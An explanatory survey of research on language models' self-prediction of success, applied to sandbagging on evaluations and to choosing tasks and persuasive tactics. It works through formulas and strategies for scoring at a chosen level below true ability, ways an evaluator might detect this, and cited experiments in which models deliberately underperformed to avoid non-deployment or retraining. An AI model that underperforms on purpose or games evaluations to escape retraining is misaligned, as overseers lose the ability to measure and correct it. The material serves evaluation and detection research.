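# Whether language models can predict their own success, and what that means for deliberate underperformance and choice of persuasive tactics

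## What it means for a language model to know its own capabilities

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Developers and government institutes test what these models can do with evaluations, or benchmarks, which usually set hundreds of questions or tasks and produce a score. Researchers also study whether a model can predict which tasks it will get right. Such a prediction is called a self-prediction. Psychologists treat self-prediction in people as part of metacognition, which *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop between monitoring (judging how well one is doing or will do) and control (using that judgement to plan, choose a strategy or shift effort).

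In this research, a model knows what it can do only to the extent that its stated estimates or its choices help predict its successes and failures. Liu and colleagues report that some researchers think any apparent metacognition in these models is only a pattern copied from human writing. That may be true, but a copied pattern that predicted a model's failures would be just as useful for the purposes discussed below.

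A model might use knowledge of its own capabilities to underperform on purpose or to choose the persuasive tactics that suit it. The question in each case is whether it needs that knowledge.

Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose. A warehouse packer sandbags if she works slowly in her first week because she has learned that her manager will use that week's output to set her daily quota. For AI systems, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be put into use if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. In *the no sandbagging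 on checkable tasks hypothesis*, Joe Carlsmith cautions that a model might also fall short because it does not know that it has the ability. This unintentional shortfall cannot be distinguished from sandbagging by the score alone.

The role of self-knowledge is easiest to see when a model aims for a particular score, say 80% of its best, that is low enough to serve its purpose but high enough not to look odd. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a model can hit a target below its true ability only if it predicts accurately which questions it can solve. An overconfident model would score below its target because it would get wrong some of the questions it meant to get right. This requirement may be too strong. A model aiming for zero can leave every question unanswered, which takes no self-knowledge, and one aiming for 80%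 of its best may only need to know its usual score.

Tactic selection means choosing the way of persuading or acting that will work best for oneself. A tenant who wants a lower rent could plead hardship or bring a table of local rents. If he is good with figures but bad at pleading, he should bring the table, even if pleading works better for most people.

### Averages, items and methods

A language model can know its own capabilities in aggregate or item by item. Before a chemistry test of 100 questions, aggregate self-knowledge would be knowing that it will get about 60 right, and item-level self-knowledge would be knowing which 60. In practice, neither guarantees the other. A model can predict its average accurately with no idea which questions it will get wrong, or rank the questions perfectly from easiest to hardest but badly misjudge how many it can answer.

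Method-level self-knowledge is a model's knowledge of which method works best when it uses it, for instance whether it argues more persuasively from statistics or from a story. This knowledge is comparative, so a model that overrates its success with every tactic by 30 percentage points will still choose the right one. The nearest established idea is what Liu and colleagues, following the psychology of learning, call conditional knowledge, which is knowing when and why a strategy is appropriate. However, a model can know when a strategy works for people in general and still be wrong about how well the strategy works for itself.

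A similar doubt applies to item-level knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the first large study of the subject, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) noted in a footnote that a model that learns to predict its own success may only be learning how hard a question is for anyone. Moran and Whiting (2026) designed a study around this distinction in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They call a model's assessment "individuated" if it is specific to that model, is made without attempting the item, and is not explained by a signal common to all models. They collected yes-or-no judgements from 20 models across six benchmarks. On the factual benchmarks, a single shared scale of difficulty accounted for most of the variation, and the models differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they said no. When one model said yes to an item and another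 said no, their answers were almost no help in predicting which would do better on it, after adjusting for overall ability.

General knowledge of which questions are hard is good enough for hitting a target score if a model fails on the same questions as everyone else. General knowledge is less useful for choosing a persuasive tactic, because knowing what usually persuades people would lead every model to the same tactic and mislead any model with unusual strengths.

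### Before the attempt and after it

In-advance confidence is the probability of success a model gives before it attempts a task, and after-the-fact confidence is the probability it gives once an answer exists. Kadavath and colleagues called the first P(IK), for "I know", and the second P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct.

A decision to take on a task can only draw on an estimate of success made in advance. A builder bidding for a fixed-price job has to judge whether he can do it before he starts, so being able to tell whether the finished wall is straight doesn't help him decide. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model carrying out a cyberattack, where one failed action may alert the defenders. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), a companion post by the same three authors, therefore uses in-advance estimates in its formal models of sandbagging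 and contract work.

The need for advance prediction is less clear for sandbagging than for contracts. A model that can reason privately can work out an answer, judge how confident it is, and then decide whether to submit that answer or a deliberately worse one, so confidence measured after answering would be enough. The model can't rehearse this way for a task that takes hours, or in a live conversation, where it can't take back an opening argument once the other person has heard it.

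Private reasoning also makes it hard to measure a model's confidence before it attempts a task. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply. On a short task, they can solve the problem there and then report how it went. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their short coding tasks. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were solving mathematics problems before reporting their confidence, which had made mathematics look like an exception to their negative result.

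### Calibration and discrimination

A model's predictions of its own success can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated model solves 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it will solve than to the tasks it will fail. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for the ranking of items, so any finding of poor calibration in their paper is about discrimination.

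Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Expected calibration error prevents this cancellation across bins by using absolute gaps. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

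The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged.

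The Brier score accounts for both respects at once. It is the average, across tasks, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and stating 50% for every task gives a score of 0.25.

Two hypothetical models show how much the measures can differ. Each attempts ten tasks and solves five. One estimates a 50% chance of success on every task, while the other estimates 90% on each of the five it will solve and 80% on each of the five it will fail.

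| | Says 50% to every task | Says 90% to solved tasks, 80% to failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 50% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The model that assigns 50% to every task has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its forecast matches its average success rate but doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. The other model's forecasts are 10 points too low on the tasks it solves and 80 points too high on those it fails, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.45 and an average signed error of 35 points. Its squared errors are 0.01 on each success and 0.64 on each failure, which average to its Brier score of 0.325. That score is worse than the first model's, although the second model gives every task it solves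 a higher probability than any task it fails.

Its fault is also much easier to correct. Anyone with a record of its past results could read 90 as "will succeed" and 80 as "will fail", and would then have a perfect forecaster. Relabelling would not help with a model that gives the same estimate every time. But the correction requires the record, and a model relying only on its own estimates would take on all ten tasks.

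One weakness of AUROC is that it depends on the mix of tasks. On a benchmark that mixes trivial and impossible items, any model with a rough sense of difficulty will get a respectable score. In Moran and Whiting's data, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the items on which all the models agreed.

### Getting an estimate out of a model

The simplest way to test whether a model knows its own capabilities is to ask it. Barkan and colleagues showed each model a Python programming problem, told it not to solve the problem, warned that wrongly predicting success could have very serious consequences, and asked it to reply with only a percentage. The form of the question makes a large difference. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, in 27% when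 it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number.

Another method measures confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so on a multiple-choice question the probability it puts on "B" can serve as its confidence in B. The two methods often disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on one hard multiple-choice benchmark, the main models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token-probability confidence on the same questions, and exceeded their accuracy by even more. Some companies do not release token probabilities, and the probability of a letter is weak evidence of whether a model could finish a long programming job.

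The remaining method is to observe what a model does. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted it from research on animals, which cannot report their own thinking. He distrusts self-reports because a model trained on so much human writing can convincingly imitate introspection. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the goal is the highest team total. A model with some sense of its own limits should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Many models did so slightly more than surface clues to difficulty could explain, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

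A model's choices are an imperfect measure of what it believes about its abilities, because they also depend on its preferences. Some of the models Ackerman tested almost never delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and we can't tell from the choice alone whether such a model is overconfident or just reluctant to delegate.

Barkan and colleagues concede that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief that guides its actions. They tested this by offering models paid contracts with a penalty for failure, and found that a simple cut-off on stated confidence predicted nearly all the decisions to accept or decline. This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects the belief behind the decision. But the prompt asked for the confidence percentage and then the decision in the same reply, so a model may only have been keeping its decision consistent with the number it had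 just written.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, with no mention of any later choice. The models then saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across combinations of model and benchmark, the median AUROC was 0.13 higher for the decision than for correctness when models chose from labelled levels of confidence, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number. For token probabilities, the median difference was about 0.02. So a stated number seems to be a fair guide to what a model will do next, but a rather poor guide to whether it is right. The models gave these ratings after answering, and we can only guess whether ratings given in advance would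 behave the same way.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped to predict when a model would abstain, but that the model's internal activity held more information than either. In one model, they also measured the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its activity while it worked on other questions. This made the model abstain less often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more often.

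No model in these experiments had an evident reason to misreport its confidence. A model that is deliberately underperforming on a test would have one, because low stated confidence makes a low score look natural. A higher estimate of its own ability might then show only in its choices in other settings or in its internal activity.

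## The theory of scoring at a chosen level below one's ability

A language model that wants to score below its ability has to decide how many questions to get wrong on purpose, and which ones. In their companion post, Barkan and colleagues describe this decision with a few equations. For each question i, the language model has an estimate p̂ᵢ of its chance of answering correctly if it tries. It fails the question deliberately with probability qᵢ, so by its own reckoning its chance of getting the question right is (1 − qᵢ)p̂ᵢ. The score it expects on a test of N questions is the average of these chances, and it chooses the values of qᵢ so that this average equals its target, T:

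(1/N) × Σ (1 − qᵢ) p̂ᵢ = T

Its actual score, X, depends on its true chance of solving each question, pᵢ:

X = (1/N) × Σ (1 − qᵢ) pᵢ

If the estimates are too high, X comes out below T.

Many sets of qᵢ satisfy the first equation. Barkan and colleagues consider two strategies, one for a model that sees a single question at a time and one for a model that sees the whole test before it starts. They give no small worked example of either, so the numerical examples below are hypothetical.

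### One question at a time

Suppose the model knows nothing about the rest of the test while it answers each question. Barkan and colleagues reason that it can only be sure of expecting T overall if it gives itself a chance of exactly T on every question. That means (1 − qᵢ)p̂ᵢ = T, or

qᵢ = 1 − T/p̂ᵢ

If a model can solve 50 of the 100 questions on a test but estimates a 90% chance of success on every question, it will fall short of a target score of 35%. To reach the target, it deliberately fails each question with probability 1 − 0.35/0.9, or about 0.61, and tries the other 39 or so. At its estimated success rate, it would get 35 of those right. It can solve only about half of them, so it scores about 19%.

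Substituting the rule for qᵢ into the equation for the actual score gives X = T × the average of pᵢ/p̂ᵢ, a general result that Barkan and colleagues do not write out. In the example, that average is 50/90, so the model gets 56% of whatever score it aims for. If it aimed for 20%, it would score 11%.

The rule stops working when the model's estimate for a question is below the target, because qᵢ would have to be negative. The best the model can do is try its hardest, and it still expects to fall short of the target on that question. Suppose a model has perfect item-level self-knowledge and gives 100% to the 50 questions it will solve and 0% to the 50 it won't. If it follows the rule, it answers 35% of the first group correctly and none of the second, so it scores 17.5%, which is lower than the overconfident model's score. To reach 35% overall, it would have to answer 70% of the questions it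 can solve, and it could only work that out if it knew that it couldn't solve half the test.

### The whole test in view

A model that can see every question in advance can choose its failures more carefully. In Barkan and colleagues' second strategy, it ranks the questions by its confidence, answers honestly from the top of the list, and fails everything below a certain point, so that its mistakes fall on the harder questions and look less suspicious. The cut-off is question n, which it answers honestly just often enough to make the sum exact:

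p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂ₙ₋₁ + (1 − qₙ) p̂ₙ = N × T

Suppose the overconfident model's estimates all lie very close to 90% but differ enough to put the questions in order. Its 38 most trusted questions add up to 34.2 expected right answers, and answering the 39th honestly eight times in nine brings the total to 35. It deliberately fails the other 61. If its ranking is of some use, and it really solves 60% of the 39 it trusts most, it gets 23 right. (It would have solved about 44% of the rest.)

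The ranking recovers only four of the 16 missing points. To hit the target, the model would have to solve 90% of the 39 questions it keeps. Its estimates need to be accurate only for those questions, and its overconfidence about the 61 it throws away does no harm. With a perfect ranking, it would solve all 39 and slightly overshoot the target.

Barkan and colleagues say that success in their sandbagging scenario depends on calibration and not on discrimination. That fairly describes the first strategy, but discrimination also matters in the second because it determines which questions the model keeps. The table shows the results for four hypothetical models that can each solve 50 of 100 questions and aim for a score of 35%.

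| Estimates | Score seeing one question at a time | Score seeing the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 35% | 35% |
| 90% for every question | 19% | 19% |
| About 90% for every question, with 60% of the top 39 solved | 19% | 23% |
| 100% for questions it will solve, 0% for the rest | 17.5% | 35% |

Real models resemble the overconfident rows. When Barkan and colleagues put models' estimates for Python programming tasks into the equations, every simulated score fell well below its target.

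### Why hard questions expose an overconfident model

Undershooting disappears when a model can solve every question on the test. Barkan and colleagues explain that overconfidence is then not a problem, because a model that expects to succeed every time is right. If it gives itself a 100% chance on each question and aims for a score of 35%, it deliberately answers 65% of the questions wrong, solves the rest and scores 35%. Its only possible error is underconfidence, which leads to a score above the target. If it gave itself a 90% chance on each question, it would deliberately answer only 61% wrong and score 39%.

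More generally, a model's true ability limits how far it can undershoot its target, because its estimate can't exceed 100%. The equation for one question at a time implies that the fraction of its target the model reaches is at least its true score. A model that can solve 90% of a test gets at least 90% of its target score, however overconfident it is, while one that can solve 20% may get as little as 20% of its target.

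For this reason, Barkan and colleagues recommend including extremely difficult questions in any test used to set a regulatory threshold. They note that in van der Weij and colleagues' experiments, models came fairly close to their target scores on questions they could always answer correctly when not sandbagging. A test made up of such questions would give a sandbagging model the best chance of hitting its target score.

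But a question may need to be harder than it looks, not just hard, to catch a model that sees the whole test. Such a model will choose an obviously impossible question as one to fail on purpose, which doesn't lower its score because it would have failed that question anyway. If a question looks easier than it is, the model will try to answer it and wrongly predict that it will succeed. A programming task with an easily overlooked special case would therefore be more useful here than an unsolved problem in mathematics.

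An evaluator also has to notice the undershooting. A score of 19% is not suspicious in itself, so the evaluator needs some idea of what the model ought to score. In Barkan and colleagues' simulation, a model triggers an alarm if it does worse than the weakest model they tested. An evaluator could also compare a model with its predecessor. In either case, a model that undershoots by a few points would probably go unnoticed.

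### Whether hitting the average takes item-level self-knowledge

Contrary to Barkan and colleagues' claim, a model can sandbag to a target score without predicting which questions it will get right. In the first row of the table, the model gives 50% to every question. These estimates don't distinguish the questions it can solve from the ones it can't, but they match its average score. If it answers honestly 70% of the time and gives a deliberately wrong answer the other 30%, it scores 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. In the notation above, every qᵢ is 0.3, which solves Barkan and colleagues' equation.

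To score at a chosen level, a model needs to know its average accuracy on the test. Misjudging that average can be as damaging as overconfidence about single questions. If a model aiming for 35% believes its average is 70% when it is 50%, it will answer honestly half the time and score 25%. A model may not know its average on an unfamiliar test, and Barkan and colleagues' first strategy assumes it knows nothing about the other questions. But evaluators often use well-known benchmarks, and a model may have read in its training data how similar models scored on them. It could use those scores as a rough estimate of its own average, though they would be out of date if it is better than its predecessors.

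A model can hit some targets without knowing even its own average score. To get 70% of its best score, it can deliberately answer a random 30% of the questions wrong and try its hardest on the others. It needs to know its average only when the target is fixed on an outside scale, such as a regulator's limit or another model's score. A regulatory threshold would give it a reason to aim for this second kind of target.

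A model that picks questions at random to get wrong deliberately will also miss its target slightly by chance. If it can solve 50 questions and answers each honestly with probability 0.7, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 50 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 3.2 questions. About 19 runs in 20 would land between 29 and 41. On the 1,140 programming tasks that Barkan and colleagues used, the standard deviation would be only about one percentage point. This assumes that a language model can deliberately make random choices. Barkan and colleagues assume the same to avoid underestimating the risk, and say that current models can do this to some extent.

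### A believable pattern of errors

Random spoiling produces the right average score but a strange set of mistakes. A model that spoils its answers to a random 30% of questions misses some easy questions that much weaker models get right, while still solving some much harder ones. An evaluator might notice this pattern by looking at individual answers, but would see nothing wrong in the total score.

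Item response theory, a branch of the study of human testing, gives a way to measure how strange a set of answers is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted a standard version of it to the answers of 192 language models. The chance that a model gives the right answer to a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. Once researchers have estimated these quantities from many models' answers, they can calculate how likely any particular pattern of right and wrong answers is for a model of a given ability. This comparison is called person-fit.

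Easy questions can expose a model that sandbags at random, because it misses too many of them. Suppose a test includes 20 easy questions with a steepness of 2, each 1.5 units below the ability of a model that honestly scores 35% overall. That model has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly, so it will miss about one of the 20. A stronger model that randomly spoils 30% of its answers to reach the same total score will miss about six. The honest model would miss six or more in only about one in 3,000 tests.

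Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on a related kind of manipulation. They used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse, and told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, in others only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, and in others only when a certain phrase appeared. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of the runs in which the caution was limited to one kind of harm and 97% of those in which it depended on the phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because a model that is more careful on every request looks much like one that is naturally careful.

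The manipulation made models look safer rather than less capable, so the figures don't apply directly to sandbagging on tests of ability. Random spoiling is probably closest to the runs where the behaviour depended on a phrase, since in both, the behaviour changes on some questions for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that their models were following a prompt, and that a model that adapted its answers to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

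Psychologists have encountered the same problem in people who fake impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test on which honest people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. People faking a disability instead scored below chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones.

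Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness on a test that involved picking the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. They analysed the 73 students who said they had mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing. In the standard version, the total score barely distinguished these students from simulated colour-blind people, with an AUROC of 0.53. Counting how often they switched between right and wrong answers raised it to 0.69, because people trying to be random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. When the squares also varied in how faint they were, counting switches no longer worked reliably, but some students could be detected because the faintness affected their answers. The students hit the average they were aiming for but still left signs of faking in the sequence of their answers. A language model with a similarly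 poor sense of randomness might do the same.

A believable pattern therefore requires item-level knowledge, because the model has to put its mistakes on the harder questions. But it may not require much self-knowledge, since a model with only the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found can fail the questions that are hard for everyone and pass the rest. Its individual strengths and weaknesses would matter only if the evaluator had a record of which questions that model had answered correctly before.

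### Substitutes for self-knowledge

A model with poor estimates of its own success can still reach a target score if it gets the missing information elsewhere, most simply from a running score. To reach 35%, it can do its best whenever its running score is below 35% and fail on purpose whenever it is above. If it is capable of scoring 35%, it will finish very close to that without predicting anything. Barkan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to give a model as little information as possible during a test that decides whether it crosses a regulatory threshold. This may be difficult for programming tasks, where a model that can run its own code can estimate its score fairly well from the results.

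Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, a series of data-analysis questions and instructed it to hide dangerous abilities. In a note before each question, they told the model that this was question 15 of 20 on a test of dangerous capabilities, that it had ten right answers so far, and that it would be retrained if it got more than ten. The model didn't need to estimate its ability, because one more right answer would be too many. It deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had solved without the note. After further training on invented documents that made the threat more credible, the figure was 96%.

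The count in this experiment was fictional and never changed, and the note also explicitly stated that the model needed to score low on the question. The result therefore shows that a model will act on a score it is given, but not whether it could keep track of its own score over a whole test. Haroen and colleagues counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and another language model, reading the reasoning, judged that the error was deliberate. That method would not work on a model that left its intent out of its written reasoning.

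Human help is a more complete substitute for self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues say it could let a model hit a target score however little the model knew about its own abilities. A developer who wanted a product to stay below a legal limit could run the test privately, see that the model scores 50%, and tell it to answer 70% of the questions honestly. The developer could also control the pattern of errors by choosing which questions the model should fail. Barkan and colleagues think this kind of sandbagging could be very hard to detect.

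Information about its own overconfidence would help a model in a similar way. If it learns that it solves half of the questions to which it gives a 90% chance of success, it can use 50% in the equation and reach its target. Barkan and colleagues suggest that future models may learn to make this correction from their training data, which will probably include research on language models' overconfidence. A general warning would be less useful than the model's own record, though, because the model could overcorrect, spoil too few questions and score above its target.

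The remaining substitute is to solve the question in private reasoning and then withhold the answer. This helps a great deal when the model can check the result, as with an equation or code it can run, but otherwise it may not help. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. If a model that solves half the questions estimates a 95% chance of being right once it has an answer, the rule for one question at a time leads to a score of 18%, slightly worse than the 19% it would have got by predicting its success before answering.

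### Failing everything, or everything on one subject

Some kinds of sandbagging take no self-knowledge. On a test that requires written answers or working code, a model can score zero by submitting nothing.

Multiple-choice tests complicate this, because a model that knows nothing will still get some answers right by luck. With ten options per question, guessing gives about 10%, as does always choosing the same letter if the right answers are evenly spread. A model can therefore imitate ignorance without knowing anything about itself or the subject. To score reliably below 10%, it has to recognise right answers and avoid them. If it knew half the answers, avoided those and guessed the rest, it would score about 5%, which would be evidence that it knew more than its score suggested. Psychologists use the same logic to detect people who fake memory loss.

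In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three small models told to "deliberately underperform" would give themselves away by scoring below chance. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, and none scored significantly below chance in any subject. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, shifted towards the middle of the list, choosing E or F 58% of the time whether or not they were right. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where the right answer was E. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the accuracy of the two models that had mostly ignored the first instruction fell as low as 2% to 3% in some subjects. They evidently knew enough to avoid right answers but didn't use that knowledge when told to underperform. All three models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning,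 and larger models may behave differently.

A model can also fail every question on one subject and answer the others honestly. To do this it must recognise the subject, which is much easier than predicting its own success. A model hiding its knowledge of dangerous chemistry could answer every chemistry question wrongly even if it was entirely mistaken about how many it would have got right. The gap would show up in a breakdown by subject, and person-fit might also flag it, as it did when models changed their behaviour for one kind of harm. But such a gap can be innocent, since a developer may have deliberately left the subject out of the training data.

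## The theory of choosing tasks and tactics by expected success

Sandbagging concerns tasks that someone has already set. An agent that can turn work down has to decide first whether to try at all. Barkan and colleagues model this decision, in the same post, as that of a contractor who receives a series of offers. Each contract pays a reward r if the contractor completes the task and costs c if it fails, while declining costs nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is

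pr − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c/(r + c)

If a failure costs as much as a success earns, the contractor should accept any task it has a better than even chance of completing. If a failure costs three times as much, it needs a chance above 75%.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies it to a system that answers questions from medical databases and must sometimes withhold an answer. The paper notes that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes including the rule in test instructions. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points, a right answer gains one, and "I don't know" scores zero.

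A contractor can follow the rule with imprecise estimates, as long as each estimate falls on the same side of the threshold as the true chance of success. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the contractor overestimates its chances by 25 points. It rightly accepts a task with a true chance of 70%, which it estimates at 95%. But it also accepts a task with a true chance of 40%, which it should have declined, because it estimates the chance at 65%.

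Barkan and colleagues leave out risk aversion because, they argue, an agent whose stakes are small compared with its wealth should care only about its average profit. If a single failure could ruin the agent, it would want a higher threshold. They apply the same logic to risky actions that an overseer might catch.

### What a selective contractor earns

Over many contracts, the expected profit per offer is

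r·f·TPR − c·(1 − f)·FPR

Here f is the share of contracts that the agent can complete. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those contracts that it accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the contracts it can't complete that it accepts. The first term is the income from successes, and the second is the cost of failures. An agent that can complete 50 of the 100 contracts it is offered might accept 40 of those 50 and 20 of the rest. If it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, it makes $40 and loses $20, a profit of 20 cents per offer.

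Barkan and colleagues used this formula to calculate what language models would earn from contracts to solve Python tasks. They set r and c to 1 and weighted the tasks so that each model could complete half of them. The models supplied only the confidence estimates, and the researchers applied the threshold. In a later live version, the models made the decisions.

A model that knew exactly which contracts it could complete would accept only that half and earn 0.5 per offer. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, is so overconfident that it would accept every contract if it used its own estimates of success without adjusting them. It would then fail on half of them and earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 per offer.

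Raising the threshold to 97%, the best value for GPT-4.1, increases the profit to about 0.1. With these settings the formula reduces to half the difference between TPR and FPR, so a profit of 0.1 means GPT-4.1 accepts about 20 percentage points more of the tasks it can do than of the tasks it can't. Correcting its overconfidence therefore achieves only about a fifth of the perfect score of 0.5, and requires a record of its results, which Barkan and colleagues used to find the threshold. Gaining the other 0.4 would require estimates that better separate the two groups of tasks, which changing the threshold can't provide.

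General ability doesn't guarantee a profit either. Llama-3-70b, the least capable model in the simulation, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) likewise found that accuracy was a poor guide to how much a model gained from answering only when confident. Gemma-2 was accurate but gained little, and Mistral gained the most of the four models despite being less accurate.

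GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer ones are also overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before acting, and their average estimates were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. A model left to itself may also apply the threshold incorrectly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%.

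### When most tasks are too hard or too easy

Self-knowledge is most valuable when an agent can complete a moderate share of the contracts it is offered. The table shows the profit per offer for four hypothetical contractors when r and c are both 1. The partly selective contractor accepts 60% of the contracts it can complete and 40% of those it can't, which earns it 0.1 per offer when f is 50%, the same as GPT-4.1.

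| Share it can complete | Declines everything | Accepts everything | Partly selective | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When the partly selective contractor can complete only 20% of the contracts, it would do better to decline them all. It is less likely to accept a contract it can't complete than one it can, but the ones it can't complete are four times as common, so it fails on 73% of those it accepts. When it can complete 80%, it would do better to accept them all, because it could have completed 73% of those it declines.

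*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves the general condition for medical decisions. Using a risk prediction to choose whom to treat is better than treating nobody only if the rate of disease among the treated is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody only if the rate among the untreated is below it. A contractor with a threshold of 50% therefore does better by choosing among contracts than by accepting or declining them all only if more than half of those it accepts succeed and fewer than half of those it declines would have succeeded. The partly selective contractor meets both conditions only when it can complete between 40% and 60% of the contracts.

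A model could widen that range by setting a stricter threshold when good contracts are rare and a looser one when they are common. In Barkan and colleagues' simulation, this adjustment didn't help much. Even with the best threshold for each value of f, the models did significantly better than chance only in a fairly narrow middle range. At very strict thresholds, which accept almost no contracts, and very loose ones, which accept almost all, the models' confidence separated good contracts from bad ones little better than chance.

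Perfect self-knowledge also helps less at the extremes. When f is 20% or 80%, an agent with it earns 0.2 more per offer than the better of the two blanket policies, compared with 0.5 more when f is 50%, because the better blanket policy is already right on 80% of offers. However, if GPT-4.1 could complete only 20% of the tasks and was overconfident enough to accept them all, it would lose 0.6 per offer.

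The success rate at which self-knowledge is most valuable depends on the stakes. If an agent can complete a fraction f of its contracts, earns r for each success and loses c for each failure, perfect self-knowledge beats the better blanket policy (accepting every contract or declining every one) by the smaller of rf and c(1 − f) per contract. This advantage peaks when f equals the acceptance threshold. If a failure costs nine times what a success earns, self-knowledge is most valuable to an agent that can complete 90% of its contracts.

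### Choosing among tactics

In the contract model, the alternative to a task is doing nothing, whereas a persuader who rejects one tactic usually chooses another. Barkan and colleagues don't discuss this case, and what follows extends their reasoning using invented figures.

Suppose a charity uses a language model to write to people who have stopped donating. The model could tell one family's story, present figures on what donations achieve, or remind readers of their past donations. It chooses the tactic with the highest success rate by its own estimates, which may be wrong.

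| Tactic | True success rate | Estimates in the right order | Estimates with the top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family's story | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Figures | 45% | 90% | 80% |
| Past generosity | 25% | 75% | 75% |

When the estimates are in the right order, the model overrates every tactic by 45 or 50 points but still chooses figures, the best one. When the top two are swapped, it tells the family's story and succeeds 30% of the time instead of 45%. Both columns contain the same three numbers, so the average overconfidence is the same.

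The model will choose the story over the figures only if it overrates the story by at least 15 points more than it overrates the figures. It could easily misjudge which of two tactics was better if their success rates were only 2 points apart, but choosing the worse one would then lower its chance of success by only 2 points.

Ranking the tactics correctly is enough only if the model has to use one of them. If each failed letter cost the charity as much as a successful one raised, none of the three tactics would be worth using, since each fails more than half the time. The model would need to know roughly how often each tactic succeeds to see that it shouldn't write at all. With its estimates of 75% and above, it would wrongly decide to write.

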